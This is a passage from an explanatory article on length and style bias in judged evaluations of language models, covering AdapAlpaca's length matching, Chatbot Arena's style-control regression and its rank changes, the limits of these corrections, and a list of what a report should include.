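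Hu and colleagues then used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of the benefit of DPO training comes from longer answers. DPO lengthened the answers of three TÜLU 2 models by about 80 words. It raised their ordinary win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points, and their win rates against answers of matched length by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. Between 68% and 84% of the gain remained after matching for length.

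Matching takes more work than a regression, because someone has to produce the opponent's answers at every length and the judge has to compare each new pair. The bands are also wide, so a 110-word answer can still be compared with a 190-word one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that forcing an answer to a given length can change its quality. An opponent told to write 900 words about a simple question will probably pad, which makes it easier to beat and may give an advantage to a model that writes very long answers.

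### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Dubois and colleagues validated their correction against Chatbot Arena, whose voters may also favor long answers. They call its rankings a "silver standard" and accept that voters may focus on surface features. Their main defense is that developers had exploited AlpacaEval's length bias in ways that human preferences would not have allowed. If so, the judge's bias was stronger than the voters', and a correction could bring the judge closer to them even if they also like long answers.

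In August 2024, the group that ran Chatbot Arena measured the voters' preference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes "style control", a regression similar to the one on AlpacaEval. Arena already used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. Style control adds terms for length and for three kinds of formatting: headers, bold text and lists. The probability that A beats B becomes

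logistic[(β_A − β_B) + γ_1 z_1 + γ_2 z_2 + γ_3 z_3 + γ_4 z_4]

where each z is a difference in style and each γ is the effect of that difference on the vote. For length, z is a rescaled version of

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

This makes the length difference relative to the answers' total length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens give 0.02 before rescaling, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens give 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula uses a difference of 20 tokens for both pairs.

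Arena's regression uses one length coefficient for all models, while AlpacaEval estimates a separate one for each. A model that always writes long answers is therefore less of a problem on Arena, because votes on other models help to estimate the effect of length. But this assumes that length influences voters equally, whichever model wrote the answer.

Length had a coefficient of 0.249, and no formatting feature exceeded 0.031. If the rescaling sets each standard deviation to 1, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes.

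The table shows how the rankings changed. Ranks allow ties, which is why four of these models start in sixth place.

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

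LMSYS calls length the dominant factor and formatting secondary, yet Claude 3 Opus rose eight places when the regression controlled only for formatting and two when it controlled only for length. One reason is that longer answers tend to have more formatting, so a regression that controls for only one can pick up part of the other's effect. The coefficient for lists was 0.111 without length in the regression and 0.031 with it. An evaluator who corrects for only one can't be sure which effect the correction has removed.

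LMSYS also warns that the analysis is observational. For example, writing out the steps of a reasoning problem can make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the regression may attribute some of the effect of accuracy to style. Randomized trials, which LMSYS said it hoped to run, would separate the two effects. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added emojis and emotional tone to the regression, with the same caveat about hidden causes.

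An older copy of Arena's leaderboard on Hugging Face listed the style-controlled rank in a separate column, where a preview of Grok 3 was third instead of first. By late October 2026, the style-controlled leaderboard had become the default for text, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Someone comparing an Arena score from 2024 with a current one may therefore be comparing an uncorrected score with a corrected one.

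Arena-Hard, which uses a language model as the judge, has offered style control since 2024, but not every tool that runs the benchmark applies it. According to EvalScope, a toolkit for evaluating models, its version doesn't support the style-controlled win rate. Two scores labeled "Arena-Hard" may therefore not be comparable, because one may be adjusted for style and the other not.

### Why these corrections can't detect off-topic detail

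The model in the earlier example won 64 of the 80 questions where its answer was longer and 6 of the 20 where it was shorter, for a raw win rate of 70%. If the difference in length is the same size in both groups, a regression with only a model term and a length term gives a corrected win rate of 57%.

Suppose two models both have these results. The first writes longer answers because it includes steps that the opponent left out. The second adds the history of electric kettles, and the judge rewards it for depth. The lengths and verdicts are the same for both models, so the regression gives both an adjusted win rate of 57%. This takes away credit that the first model earned but may be about right for the second, and the calculation can't distinguish the two cases.

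The length-balanced and length-normalized rates also don't account for whether the extra text is relevant. Style control counts headers, bold text and lists as well as tokens, but it counts a list of irrelevant facts the same as a list of instructions.

AdapAlpaca has a different limitation. Comparing the long, incomplete kettle answer with a complete one of similar length removes its length advantage, but the judge still has to notice that two steps are missing. In the tests of image judges described earlier, more than half of the judges' preference for the more informative answer remained after the lengths were equalized, even though people had chosen the other answer.

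An evaluator could add relevance to the regression by counting useful and off-topic words separately, then removing only the effect of the off-topic words. The mathematics is no harder, but a person or a model first has to decide which words are useful, and if a model decides badly, its mistakes will affect the correction.

Correcting for length also doesn't remove the judge's other preferences. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that the preferences of language-model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment, so a higher length-controlled win rate is not by itself evidence that a model is more accurate or follows instructions better.

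### What to report about length

Readers can't judge how far length affected a result from a single win rate, corrected or not. A report of judged results should include:

- the average answer length of each model and its opponent, with the unit, and the share of questions on which the model's answer was longer;
- the win rate before and after correction, with the name of the method and any other features it controls for;
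- any instruction about length that the models received, and any limit at which their answers were cut off;
- the judge's exact version and prompt, including any mention of detail or brevity, and the treatment of ties and answer order;
- the win rate on pairs of similar length, with the number of pairs;
- the judge's error rates on padded answers and on longer answers that cover fewer points;
- people's verdicts on a sample of the pairs that the longer answer won.

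A report can give the main figures in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "Model A won 61% of 805 comparisons with model B, and 52% after controlling for length. A's answers averaged 410 words and B's averaged 260, and A's were longer on 88% of questions. A won 51% of the 140 comparisons in which the two answers were within 25% of each other in length. Two readers checked 50 of the comparisons that A won with a longer answer, and found that in 18 of them the extra text did not help to answer the question."
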